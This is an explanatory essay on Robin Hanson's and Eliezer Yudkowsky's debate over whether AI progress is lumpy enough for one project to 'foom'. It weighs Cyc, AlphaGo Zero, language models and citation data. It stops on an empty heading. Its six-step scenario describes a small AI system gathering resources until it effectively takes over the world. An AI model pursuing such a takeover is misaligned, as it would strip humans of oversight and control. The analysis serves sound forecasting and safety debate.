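# Robin Hanson's doubts about a narrow human range and lumpy gains in intelligence

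## The 2008 debate and the three questions in it

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since 2008 that artificial intelligence will improve through many small advances by many contributors, so no single project is likely to leap far ahead of the rest of the world. He developed the argument against Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects that a machine able to redesign itself could quickly outrun everyone else. Their disagreement bears on how much work separates human-level AI, which can do about what a typical skilled person can do across most mental tasks, from superintelligence, which is far more able than the best people across most of those tasks. It also bears on how wide the human range is, from the least to the most able people. Hanson has written mostly about the size of innovations and about who gets ahead, and only indirectly about that range.

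### The exchange

Hanson and Yudkowsky shared a blog, Overcoming Bias, and debated the matter there from June to December 2008, most heavily in the last two months. Two guests, Carl Shulman and James Miller, also contributed posts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, collected the whole exchange in a free ebook, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

The debate started from an idea that Yudkowsky credited to the mathematician I. J. Good. A machine smarter than its designers would also be better at designing machines than they are, so it could build a smarter one, which could build a smarter one again. Good called this an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky pictured it beginning with a small programming team and "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed.

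Hanson opened the November round with an imaginary company, UberTool, which asks a venture capitalist to fund a set of tools that improve one another. UberTool plans to keep the gains to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He then asked why anyone who doubted UberTool should believe the same story about a small team with an AI.

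A few days later Hanson listed where he and Yudkowsky agreed. Both thought machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should already be working on how to make it "friendly". Both also thought that programmers writing such a machine directly would need a few big insights and many small ones. They disagreed modestly about the most likely route. Hanson favoured emulation, scanning a human brain and running a model of it on a computer, while Yudkowsky favoured AI that people write from scratch. They disagreed much more about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

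Hanson, too, expected rapid change. He extrapolated from the past arrivals of animal brains, humans, farming and industry to a further jump in growth, after which the world economy would double every week to every month. He gave the pattern a quarter to a half chance of breaking. Yudkowsky objected that even this rate might be too slow, since nothing would hold a self-improving AI to a doubling time of a month.

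The two debated in person on 29 June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Yudkowsky argued that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs, and Hanson argued against this. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, when twenty fewer people were counted. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson (2011) gave the win little weight because he thought contrarians usually win such debates.

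### Architecture, content and foom

At Jane Street, Hanson traced much of the dispute to a disagreement over whether a mind's power comes mainly from its architecture or its content. Architecture is the overall design of a mind or AI system, and content is the accumulated knowledge, skills, special-purpose tools and detail that it uses. In a library, the cataloguing scheme and shelf arrangement are the architecture, and the books are the content. Hanson thinks power comes mostly from content, for reasons covered in a separate section.

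The boundary between architecture and content is less firm than the library makes it look. Hanson calls a change "architectural" when it is a single discrete change with big consequences. When Yudkowsky pressed him on how much better than a human brain a mind could be, he granted that it could be vastly better, but said he would call most of the difference content where Yudkowsky might call it architecture. He added that architecture in a million little pieces is more or less content. By that usage, an engineer who improves a system's design through ten thousand small refinements has added content. The distinction depends on the size of a change as much as on its kind, which makes it easy to win part of the argument by definition.

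Hanson gave his fullest description of foom, or local takeoff, in an August 2017 blog post. In this scenario, one initially small AI project quickly becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined.

1. A small team runs an AI system. The resources and abilities of both are tiny on a world scale.
2. The team finds one big innovation in architecture and applies it, and the system performs far better.
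3. The team and its improved system can now quickly find several more related innovations, which raise performance further.
4. Meanwhile the other AI teams, and everyone else, improve much less.
5. With all the innovations in place, the system beats the entire rest of the world at one key task or more. The task might be theft, which includes keeping others from stealing back. It might be innovation, in the sense of making itself better at a wide range of mental tasks with the same resources.
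6. The system uses this advantage to gather resources until it has in effect taken over the world, within hours to months.

Hanson allowed one variant, in which the system might cross a natural threshold or reach an economy of scale instead of finding a chain of innovations. Beyond that point, a larger system would have abilities far out of proportion to its size. He compared the resulting power to what the first team to build an atomic bomb would have had if it could also have used the bomb to conquer the world.

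In Hanson's sense, believing in foom requires believing that a team which starts out small could quickly become vastly better at improving its own abilities than everyone else put together, including the other teams trying to do the same thing. A person can reject this and still believe that machines will soon be much smarter than people, and that a world full of smart machines will grow and innovate far faster than ours. The ebook's foreword uses the word more loosely, for AIs improving their own capabilities very quickly, whether or not this happens within a single team, so someone who defends "foom" in that sense may be defending something Hanson accepts.

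In December 2008 Hanson guessed that this would take more than twenty orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of growth, or some sixty doublings, in roughly a week. He was measuring total capacity to do things, something like economic output. The world holds about ten orders of magnitude of people, so a machine that could overpower them all would need about that much more capacity than one person, and it would presumably start well below one person. Yudkowsky rejected the figure. He expected some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before it mastered nanotechnology (manufacturing at the scale of molecules), and more after that. He also wrote that his core argument did not need a week and that a foom lasting two years would still support it. A two-year foom is slower than anything in Hanson's 2017 description, so how far the two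 men disagree depends partly on which version of the scenario they are discussing.

### The village idiot and Einstein

On 23 May 2008, several months before the main debate, Yudkowsky published a short essay, *My Childhood Role Model*, with a picture that became a standard reference for how fast AI might pass through human levels of ability. Yudkowsky (2008) observed that in everyday life people treat intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other, because other humans are the only minds they deal with socially. He drew a longer line on which a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end, the last two almost on top of each other. The line continues to the right towards minds such as a "Jupiter Brain", a computer the size of a planet.

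Yudkowsky put the village idiot next to Einstein because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he considered any genetic differences between them "engine tweaks". He argued that the step in brain design from a chimpanzee to the village idiot is far larger, and that a chimpanzee could not tell the two humans apart. He defended the empty space to Einstein's right on the grounds that evolution fitted human brains for hunting deer and arguing over the meat. They are badly suited to physics, and even with trillions of synapses firing, a brain struggles to multiply two three-digit numbers. He conceded that his examples of greater minds came from science fiction and that reasoning from fiction is a fallacy.

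The essay gives relative distances rather than dates, but a forecast follows easily from it. Suppose AI advances along the line at a steady pace and takes fifty years to get from the mouse to Einstein. If the human range takes up one hundredth of that distance, AI will pass from the village idiot to Einstein in six months. People would see decades of machines less intelligent than any human, then a brief period of machines with human-level ability, then machines more intelligent than any human. That period would be even shorter if the machines sped up progress by helping with the research.

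The weak point is the assumption of a steady pace along that particular line. Yudkowsky's axis carries no units. He defended it as a measure of difference in brain design, while the forecast needs a measure of the work that AI developers must do, and there is no guarantee that the two agree. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein "should be way off on the right". On a scale of what each man can achieve in physics, Hofstadter's placement looks the more natural one. (Yudkowsky has since said that he underestimated how long AI would take over this stretch.)

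Hanson did not dispute that human brains share a design. In 2011 he wrote that there is little reason to believe people with high IQs have a feature of brain architecture that people with low IQs lack. Yudkowsky took the shared design as a sign that the gap between the idiot and Einstein is small. A defender of Hanson could argue instead that if one architecture produces both, minds can differ greatly in what they achieve without differing in architecture, and finding the right architecture may still leave most of the work to do. Hanson did not draw this conclusion in the 2011 piece.

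### Distance, step size and who takes the steps

Midway through the Jane Street debate Yudkowsky complained that Hanson kept sliding between two claims. One was that the gap between people and far better minds did not exist or could not be crossed. The other was that many parties would cross it together. Yudkowsky wanted to keep "Does that potential exist?" apart from "Is that potential centralized?" The separation is useful, and it needs one addition, because the size of the steps is a further matter on which the answers to both can turn. That makes three questions:

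- How far above human level does superintelligence lie?
- Are the steps on the way few and large, or many and small?
- Could one project take them alone?

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about distance than the tone of the debate implies. An audience member asked Hanson whether a room-sized object brought back from a thousand years in the future would let its owner take over the world. Hanson had "no doubt of that", and when Yudkowsky held up a mobile phone and asked about an object of that size, Hanson answered "Probably". Neither man had a unit for measuring distance. Later work often uses effective compute, which is the computing power used to build an AI system, adjusted upward for better algorithms so that both kinds of progress fit on one scale. An algorithm that gets the same result with half the computation doubles effective compute.

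Step size depends on lumpiness, which is how much of total progress comes from a few large innovations rather than many small ones. Inheriting a house, for example, is a lumpier way to gain wealth than saving a little every month for thirty years. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that examples of big, lumpy innovations that made a large difference to a system's performance could change his view of intelligence. He said he would give particular weight to important architectural differences between the brains of humans and other primates.

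How far intelligence can improve does not determine how large each improvement is. Hanson's twenty orders of magnitude could come from twenty innovations that each multiply ability by ten, or from about 4,600 improvements of one percent each. Similarly, ability could double through one innovation or through seventy improvements of one percent. Hanson made a related point in December 2008, after Yudkowsky had emphasized how poorly evolution designed the brain and how much it could be improved on. Hanson agreed that there were probably substantial architectural improvements to find, but denied that this showed how much architecture contributes relative to content, or how easily anyone could find many powerful improvements quickly.

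The size of the steps also does not determine how fast progress is. At one a day, those 4,600 small improvements would take almost thirteen years, and at a hundred a day about a month and a half. Hanson's view that progress comes in small pieces therefore implies that getting from human-level AI to superintelligence would take a lot of work, but it would take a long time only if the improvements do not start coming much faster.

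Whether one project could do it alone depends partly on lumpiness. In a November 2008 post, Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others, using lawnmower and mobile phone makers as examples. One factor is "lumpy design". The more quality depends on a few crucial choices, the more it varies between firms. Others include how unequal the competitors' resources are, how much each needs inputs from the rest, and how easily information leaks. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added to it, notably how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further progress. At Jane Street an audience member raised much the same point, asking whether a series of improvements that each made the next one easier would soon look like one or two big jumps. Hanson replied that what matters is how many people are making the improvements. He said a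 programming language with many users improves faster than one with few, and a project alone in a basement would need some other, huge advantage to compensate.

People combine the answers in different ways. A writer for Econlib (2013) agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would emerge gradually and from many places, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all. Hanson accepts one large step, the arrival of working brain emulations. He said in 2011 that an emulation does not work at all until it is right, and then it works as well as a person and can be copied. Who benefits would depend on which part of the technology came last. If it were an expensive scan, he expected a big consortium to form and pay for it, so the jump would be sudden but shared. If it were the modelling of brain cells, nobody could predict when it would succeed, and he thought the outcome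 would be more disruptive. Cheap computing would increase the danger, because the first group to succeed could then run many copies at once.

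## Why Hanson thinks ability comes mostly from accumulated content

After describing UberTool, the imaginary company whose tools improve one another, Hanson turned to Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who had tried something close to its plan. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and the team went on to make them. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a working system with a mouse, linked text, email and video conferencing, long before most people had any of these. If any small group could pull away from everyone else by improving its own tools, Engelbart's team seemed likely to.

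Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team broke up. Hanson and Yudkowsky drew different lessons from this. Hanson pointed out that the tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. He doubted that Engelbart would have gained much from travelling forward in time to watch a demonstration of modern software. Before most tools work well, they need a few key ideas and also "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate from a large community of people who build and use them.

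Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop lacked its most important step, because a better mouse helps an engineer without changing the engineer's brain, while an AI could install an improvement in itself. Hanson granted that this would be new, but he noted that economies had met many new sources of growth before and few had changed the overall rate much. Engelbart's team had no such AI, so its history cannot settle the dispute. It does show that a group can foresee the right design decades early and still gain no lasting lead from it.

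In 2010 Hanson compared minds with cities. He cited an estimate that the land in and around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, and argued that it is valuable mainly because of how the city is organised, which nobody understands at a deep level. Yet nobody expects a genius to discover a theory of cities and use it to build a vastly better city in the desert. "What makes cities work well is mostly getting lots of details right", he wrote, and he thought the same of minds, whose parts also depend on one another in intricate ways. The comparison illustrates his view, but it is not evidence that minds are like cities in this respect, which Yudkowsky disputes.

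### Cyc

The AI researcher Hanson relied on most was Douglas Lenat. In the 1980s Lenat built Eurisko, a program that solved problems using rules of thumb. Some of these rules could rewrite other rules and even themselves. The rule "investigate extreme cases", for example, led to "investigate cases close to extremes". After a while Eurisko stopped finding useful changes. Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge to go further, since the more knowledge a system has, the faster it can learn. His next project, Cyc, employed people to enter common-sense knowledge by hand as logical statements, with the aim of giving the system enough knowledge to read and learn for itself.

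Hanson defended Cyc in his December 2008 post *I Heart Cyc*. He summed up Lenat's lesson as "architecture is overrated" and found it reasonable. Hanson expected that if knowing a lot mattered as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge, because no other source came near it in size and scope. But Cyc held such a small fraction of common sense that it gave him little reason for optimism about human-level AI any time soon.

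Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost no knowledge at all. He proposed replacing every English word in a system with a random string of letters and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, would play just as well, but Cyc would be left with statements that one meaningless string is the capital of another. Hanson answered that conversation is a real ability, yet a person would lose it under the same replacement.

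Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, and no leading AI system today relies on it. By 2011 Hanson allowed that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong content or format. But he kept the general claim, writing that the breadth of future superintelligences would come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources", with new architecture a minor addition. He also observed that most AI successes come when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously. His remarks about computing power proved a better forecast than anything he wrote about Cyc. They also fit a little awkwardly with the rest of his argument, since a system that improves when someone gives it more chips does not have to wait for thousands of people to contribute small insights.

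### The list in *The Age of Em*

Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em*, about a world run by brain emulations, packs fifteen arguments against foom into one paragraph. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes it in full. Six of the arguments bear directly on content and architecture:

- In sixty years of AI research, high-level architecture has made only a modest difference to how well systems perform.
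- New proposals for AI architectures are increasingly rare.
- Progress in algorithms seems to be driven by progress in hardware.
- Brains resemble ecosystems, cities and economies, in which a mass of capable detail matters more than architecture.
- People are bad at most mental tasks that their ancestors had no use for.
- Many distinct modules in the brain contribute to each task, which would explain why people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others.

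Hanson cites a 2013 study by Katja Grace for the claim about hardware and a 2012 study by Hampshire and colleagues for the claim about modules. He asserts the other four claims without giving them their own references. For the paragraph as a whole, he also refers readers to the 2008 debate, where he had made many of the same points. One reader, Romeo Stevens, complained under the blog post that the cited works do not support Hanson's conclusions nearly as strongly as his wording implies, and Muehlhauser agreed.

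Hanson's case depends most on his argument about modules. Psychologists find that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on very different ones, and Yudkowsky took this as a sign of a single general mechanism. But if each task draws on many modules and the tasks share most of them, a person with several good modules will do well at everything. A designer would then have no single mechanism to find and improve. The claim about rare new architectures has held up least well. About a year after the book's publication, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

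### Yudkowsky's ten insights

At the Jane Street debate in 2011, Yudkowsky estimated that AI needed about ten more major insights. He based this on a comparison of what was understood and what was still open in an encyclopedia of cognitive science, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causality as the size of one insight. He called the estimate an intuitive judgement. He also argued that the brain's design was too small to contain a thousand deep principles, because the human genome holds about 750 megabytes, most of which he considered junk, and its 30,000 or so genes have to build the whole body.

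Later in the debate Hanson said that foom would require many powerful architectural insights, and Yudkowsky answered that "one or two" seemed closer. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's figure of ten, because ten is his estimate of how many insights it takes to build a mind that rivals the brain, while a project would need one or two to pull ahead.

The genome limits how complicated the brain's starting design can be, but we can infer little from that limit about how much the brain must learn afterwards. A newborn has the complete genome but cannot yet do any job. Hanson and Yudkowsky both knew that an AI would need a source for this learned content. Yudkowsky expected a well-designed AI to go onto the internet and very quickly absorb what people had written there. Hanson said that machines were far behind people and would stay behind unless they could somehow "inherit what we have". Both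 descriptions partly fit language models, though neither man was describing one.

### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used two neural networks, one to suggest moves and one to judge positions, and learned partly from the games of human experts. AlphaGo Zero used one network and started with no human games and no hand-written features of good play. It played against itself, adjusted the network towards the moves that won, and used the improved network to play the next games. After three days of self-play it was better than any human. The finished program ran on four of Google's specialised AI chips.

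In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky gave three reasons for counting AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. DeepMind discarded all the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries and ended up with a stronger player. A single laboratory did this with a simple design, while Hanson expected AI firms to depend on components from many specialised suppliers. Progress was also very fast. In about two years, computer Go went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far beyond any human, without any program needing to redesign itself. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have lost money betting against progress this fast.

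Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system, in which a program can generate all the experience it needs by playing itself. He answered that people had the same rules and board and still took centuries to develop their knowledge of the game. If Hanson now wanted to claim that the wider world contains facts that even a very fast learner could not pick up quickly, Yudkowsky asked him to write that assumption down so that everyone could watch for evidence against it.

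Hanson replied that computer science has long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks. A short program can sort a list better than anyone, and linear regression, which fits a line to data, predicts better than people on many problems. He considered AlphaGo Zero one more such tool, and said that adding one was weak evidence about whether simple tools would ever be enough. Programmers already have many powerful tools, but they solve most problems with complicated combinations of them, and their main difficulty is managing the complexity. Hanson agreed that neither side could easily prove the other wrong. He proposed looking at how complex the strongest and broadest systems are. At the time the human brain was the only clear example, and he expected artificial systems to provide more evidence when they arrived.

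His reply was reasonable about AlphaGo Zero, since the program could only play Go. But in it he also estimated that, at past rates, human-level AI might take centuries, which now looks much too slow.

### Language models

Large language models come much closer to the broad systems that Hanson said would count as evidence. Developers train them to predict the next word across a large share of everything people have written, and the models learn facts, arguments, programming languages and habits of reasoning from that text. This is good evidence for Hanson's claim that a capable mind needs a great deal of accumulated content, much of it from other people. No one has produced a comparably broad model by leaving out human writing, as DeepMind left out the human games.

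The way models acquire this content favours Yudkowsky. Lenat's staff entered facts one at a time, and Hanson had expected programmers to do a lot of this before a machine could learn by reading. Language models skipped that stage. One design, simple enough to describe in a few pages, learns from text on law, chemistry and cookery without a separate module for each, and engineers use much the same design for images and speech. Hanson could reply that a trained model contains billions of learned numbers, which are content in his sense, and Yudkowsky could reply that a simple learning procedure produced them all. Both descriptions are accurate, so it is more useful to ask how much content a newcomer would need and how fast it could get it than to ask whether a finished model is architecture or content. A newcomer can copy most of the internet in weeks, so content slows it down less than Hanson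 implied, but its competitors can copy the same text.

Hanson discussed language models in a 2023 interview with Hanania, *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*. He took up another idea of Lenat's, that knowledge runs from the very general to the very specific and most of the useful knowledge is specific. The manager of a coal plant needs some physics, but also needs to know where the pipes run and who works the night shift. Hanson granted that each piece of general knowledge is more useful than a specific one, but thought there was too little general knowledge to outweigh the rest. He said machine learning had succeeded mainly where data was plentiful, as in games or internet text, and that most firms had so little data that they would do better with linear regression. He thought future systems would have to learn from people who already know the world, or by slow trial and error.

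Language models fit the last part well, but they have weakened the point about firms, because a company can now describe a task to a model in a paragraph instead of collecting thousands of examples. Much of what the plant manager knows is still not written down, so a model has to get it from the manager or discover it on the job.

In *AI Risk Again* (March 2023), Hanson called the new chatbots "especially unlike" the systems that people feared, which were broad, self-improving agents with hidden intentions. He added a few days later that even a next-word predictor with human-level performance could not foom for that reason alone. It would also need to be very good at designing and testing new AI architectures, and even that might not be enough. His contrast is much weaker now that models work as agents and do a growing share of AI research. His added condition is still a valid test, and models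 are getting closer to meeting it. More recently he has written mostly about other topics. Of twelve posts on his blog between mid-September and late October 2026, ten were about culture or morality and one, *Don't Other AIs*, was about AI.

### Scoring the predictions

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn checked whose predictions in the debate had done better. To avoid picking favourable quotations, 1a3orn used only the debate ebook, and mostly predictions that its authors repeated. For each prediction, 1a3orn asked whether the following fifteen years would have surprised a believer in Hanson or a believer in Yudkowsky more.

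| Subject | Yudkowsky's view | Hanson's view | Better prediction, according to 1a3orn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | Hopeless | Promising | Yudkowsky |
| What comes first | AI written by people | Brain emulations, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Sharing learned content between AIs | Hard, even between similar designs | Easy once designs converge | Hanson |
| Improvements made by one project | Mostly stay there | Spread to others | Hanson |
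| Computing power | Much less important than algorithms | Very important | Hanson |
| Human content | A good design can skip much of it | Essential | Unclear, leaning to Hanson if language models are the way forward |

Overall, 1a3orn put Hanson a little ahead, and thought that a reader who weighted the subjects differently could call it a draw or a clear win for Hanson.

The verdict on computing power is the best supported. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as smart as a person could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. The current AI boom began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network whose makers used graphics chips to train it at an unusually large size. From then until 2020, the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months. This shows that nobody found a better design that could manage with far less, but it doesn't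 rule one out.

Sharing is more doubtful. 1a3orn pointed out that AI developers had converged on the transformer, as Hanson predicted, and that they routinely adapt a network trained for one purpose to another. People can also merge two image generators with a common origin by averaging their internal numbers. A commenter objected that developers cannot directly transfer what one language model has learned to another. They can train one on the other's output, but they mostly train new models from scratch and throw the old ones away. This is a good objection to the third row of the table, but it does not affect the fourth, because a published improvement to the transformer helps every laboratory that uses it, whether or not learned content can be transferred between models.

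The scoring is also limited because 1a3orn skimmed parts of the 700-page book and scored only six items. Some of the other disagreements were too vague to score. Yudkowsky later said that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, had turned out simpler and more general than even he had argued for against Hanson, but 1a3orn searched the ebook and could not find that argument. On whether progress comes from a few large insights or many small ones, 1a3orn thought that Hanson was right about how AI developers work, but that Yudkowsky did better if "few insights" meant a simple design.

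Two things have changed since 2023. First, developers now give a model problems whose answers a computer can check, let it reason at length, and reinforce the reasoning that led to correct answers. Tillman (2026) considers this a likely cause of a recent speed-up in general AI progress. The method resembles AlphaGo Zero's training because the model learns from its own attempts as well as from human examples, so the verdict on human content should move somewhat towards Yudkowsky. It should not move all the way, because developers start with a model already trained on a vast amount of human writing. Long reasoning also uses more computing power, which strengthens the verdict for Hanson on the importance of computing power.

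AIs have also begun to exchange content with each other. 1a3orn wrote earlier that they did not yet do this because they were not enough like agents. Today's agents do it mostly in ordinary language and computer code, which any other model can read whatever its internal design. Yudkowsky had expected differences in design to be a great barrier to such exchange.

### The case for a simple core

A minority of AI safety researchers accept most of this history but still expect something like foom. They think language models will never reach superintelligence and that a much simpler, more efficient kind of AI will replace them. On this view, Hanson could be right about language models but wrong about superintelligence.

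Their evidence is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which consists of roughly a hundred million similar units, each with about six layers of cells. They interpret the cortex as a single learning algorithm that starts out almost blank and has to be simple enough for the genome to specify. With no change in that design, people invented farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. So a simple algorithm can learn almost anything, though neuroscientists have not yet worked out what it is.

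Some who hold this view expect such an AI to train on a single gaming graphics card. They also think it would take at most about thirty person-years of research and two calendar years to go from the first impressive results to superintelligence. They compare it to AlphaZero, which learned without human games. Most of the work went into reaching the level of a skilled player, and going far beyond it took little more. A language model gets much of its ability by imitating people, so they expect it to struggle once it has learned what people already know.

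An obvious objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Defenders of the idea answer that simple ideas can stay hidden for a long time. One of their examples is the wheeled suitcase, which could have been made many years earlier. They concede that such cases are rare among very profitable technologies. The suitcase is also no reason to think that anyone will find this particular algorithm soon.

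The argument from the cortex also leaves out how much people learn from others. Each person spends some twenty years doing so, and large populations developed farming and science over thousands of years. Hanson made this point in 2011 with a thought experiment in which a group of people are given better brains and left in a forest, cut off from everyone else. He expected the rest of humanity to outcompete them, because it would still have everything it had built up since people first had language. The thought experiment applies less well to a fast machine with internet access than to an AI that starts from nothing, because the machine would not be cut off in this way.

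The prediction that language models will stall has also become harder to defend. These models can now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and training on checkable problems lets them learn things that no human text contains. Several newer network designs have matched the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that scale and data have mattered more than the choice among known designs. An undiscovered design could still be far better, and the cortex is the best reason to believe that one exists.

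## Whether progress comes in many small steps or a few large ones

An undiscovered design could put one AI project far ahead only if the design is a very large step by itself. Hanson thinks such steps are rare, based mostly on the history of innovation outside AI.

### From small innovations to small leads

Hanson starts from economists' finding that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. In 2019 he gave AI Impacts the example of locomotives. The speed and energy efficiency of the best locomotive available have sometimes jumped since about 1800, but the biggest jumps are a small part of the total gain. Software has a similar history in some areas. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites Katja Grace's 2013 study of chess, Go and several other computing problems, where algorithms mostly improved in increments that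 formed a fairly smooth curve. Grace warned that the estimates took a lot of judgement and probably favoured problems on which progress was fast.

Hanson's explanation extends his view that most useful knowledge is specific. He thinks most tools also help with only one narrow job, and that their sizes follow a power law, with a great many small tools and a few very large ones. If a typical innovation improves one tool by some percentage, most innovations add little to the total because most tools are small. He sees no reason why the tools that make up intelligence should be different.

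In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), Hanson accepted that change is often lumpy within a narrow technology, but argued that the lumps average out over a category as wide as "mental tasks". If mental work consisted of a hundred equally valuable tasks, a discovery that doubled output on one of them would raise the total by 1%.

Finally, secrets leak. In his 2011 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson said that software companies that move to Silicon Valley accept losing secrets through departing employees because they gain other companies' secrets the same way. One team might have thirty insights that its rival lacks, but the rival would have thirty of its own, so neither would be far ahead. Yudkowsky replied that the US National Security Agency keeps its secrets, and that a company could too if it spent more money on secrecy.

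A few secret insights give a team a much larger lead if progress comes in large steps. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has to become a thousand times better by some measure, and each step improves it by 1%. The improvements multiply, so this takes ln 1000 / ln 1.01, or about 694 steps. A team with ten steps that nobody else knows is ahead by about 10% (1.01^10 ≈ 1.10). Now suppose that three insights, each worth a factor of ten, produce the same thousandfold gain. A team with one secret insight is ahead by a factor of ten. To get that lead from 1% steps, it would have to keep about 231 of them secret, a third of the total.

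Yudkowsky recalled an analysis by Carl Shulman in which a company whose brain emulations ran 10% faster than anyone else's would soon control the whole market. Hanson answered that it is hard to be better at many things at once, and that being twice as good at one thing is often not much of an advantage. Yudkowsky conceded the point in practice, because real markets are inefficient. He mentioned a study in which some factories were five times as productive as others, yet the less productive ones still took ten years to go out of business.

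### Lumpy tasks

Hanson's point about breadth assumes that a discovery usually improves only a few tasks. Whether that is true depends on how AI systems divide up the work, which he discussed in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019). The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that advanced AI could consist of many separate services, such as planning, testing software or interpreting requests, often from different firms. Each service's job would be so narrow that the service would be unlikely to take over the world to do it.

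Hanson considered this similar to his own argument, but noted that Drexler was writing about lumpy tasks, not lumpy innovation. Tasks are lumpy when one big system does many of them much more efficiently than a set of small systems could. A company could build one enormous all-purpose system through thousands of small improvements, so tasks can be lumpy even when innovation is not.

Drexler's critics expected tasks to be lumpy. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that in deep learning a single system trained on a whole problem tends to outperform one that people assemble from parts. Hanson compared this to the prediction, which he attributed to Marx and Engels among others, that a few giant firms would take over the economy. Economists have since found that firms grow large for particular reasons, such as work that needs close coordination, and that smaller firms are otherwise more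 efficient. Hanson added that even the best machine-learning systems had a lot of internal structure, and that broader systems would need more.

So far the critics have been closer to the truth about tasks, since one language model can translate, plan and test software. This weakens Hanson's point about breadth. If one model does all hundred tasks in the example above, a single change to it can improve all of them at once. How large such changes are, and whether one company can keep them to itself, are separate questions.

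### The citation test

In March 2018 Hanson proposed a way to check whether AI research is unusually lumpy. Bigger advances attract more citations, so if machine learning depends on a few huge advances, its citations should be spread less evenly across papers than those in other fields. He thought there should be enough data to show this even if only the previous five years were unusual, and he expected to find little difference.

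He relied on a review that the journal *Science* had just published. Papers in some fields collect many more citations than papers in others, but when researchers divided each paper's count by the average for its field and year, the results for most fields followed the same curve, so a paper with ten times its field's average was about equally rare in those fields.

Hanson soon added the caveat that citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field and not on the size of the advance. The best paper might get a thousand citations and the tenth best a hundred, whether the best was ten times as important or only slightly better. Every field would then have the same citation curve, however lumpy its progress. Hanson thought this unlikely and wanted clear evidence for it. He also suggested looking at patents.

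The evidence for a shared curve is weaker than Hanson assumed. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, had already checked an earlier version of the claim. They found that many fields look fairly similar, but there are too many exceptions for the curve to be universal. Two of the original researchers then got nearly all fields to match by also raising the corrected counts to a fitted power, according to *Science of science* (2022). But this match does not support Hanson's test, because raising the counts to a power stretches or squeezes the distribution. Using a different power for each field can therefore remove the differences in inequality that he wanted to measure.

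Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, provide part of the data that the test needs. They measured citation inequality in computer science with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every paper gets the same number of citations and close to 1 if a single paper gets nearly all of them. It rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 after 2017, the year the transformer appeared, and then eased slightly. A believer in lumpy AI progress would have predicted a rise, but the figures cover all of computer science and do not compare it with other fields. Lu and colleagues interpret the rise as a narrowing of attention, and more than half of the moves they recorded between subfields were into AI. Newcomers citing the same few papers could raise the coefficient without any change in how important those papers were.

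Some readers of Hanson's post objected that companies keep their most important advances secret. He replied that people who thought progress had become lumpy were pointing to published results. This was a fair answer in 2018, but leading companies now publish much less about how they build their models.

Hanson also said that two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence against him than AlphaGo Zero alone, since one large lump, like one large earthquake, is weak evidence of how often large ones happen. He did not specify how big the lumps had to be or how close together. Lu and colleagues count three major breakthroughs in fourteen years: AlexNet, the transformer and large language models. A critic could say that these count as big lumps in a row. Hanson could answer as he did in 2019 about AlphaGo, which he called a lump but no larger than others in seventy years of computing.

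### How unequal a power law is

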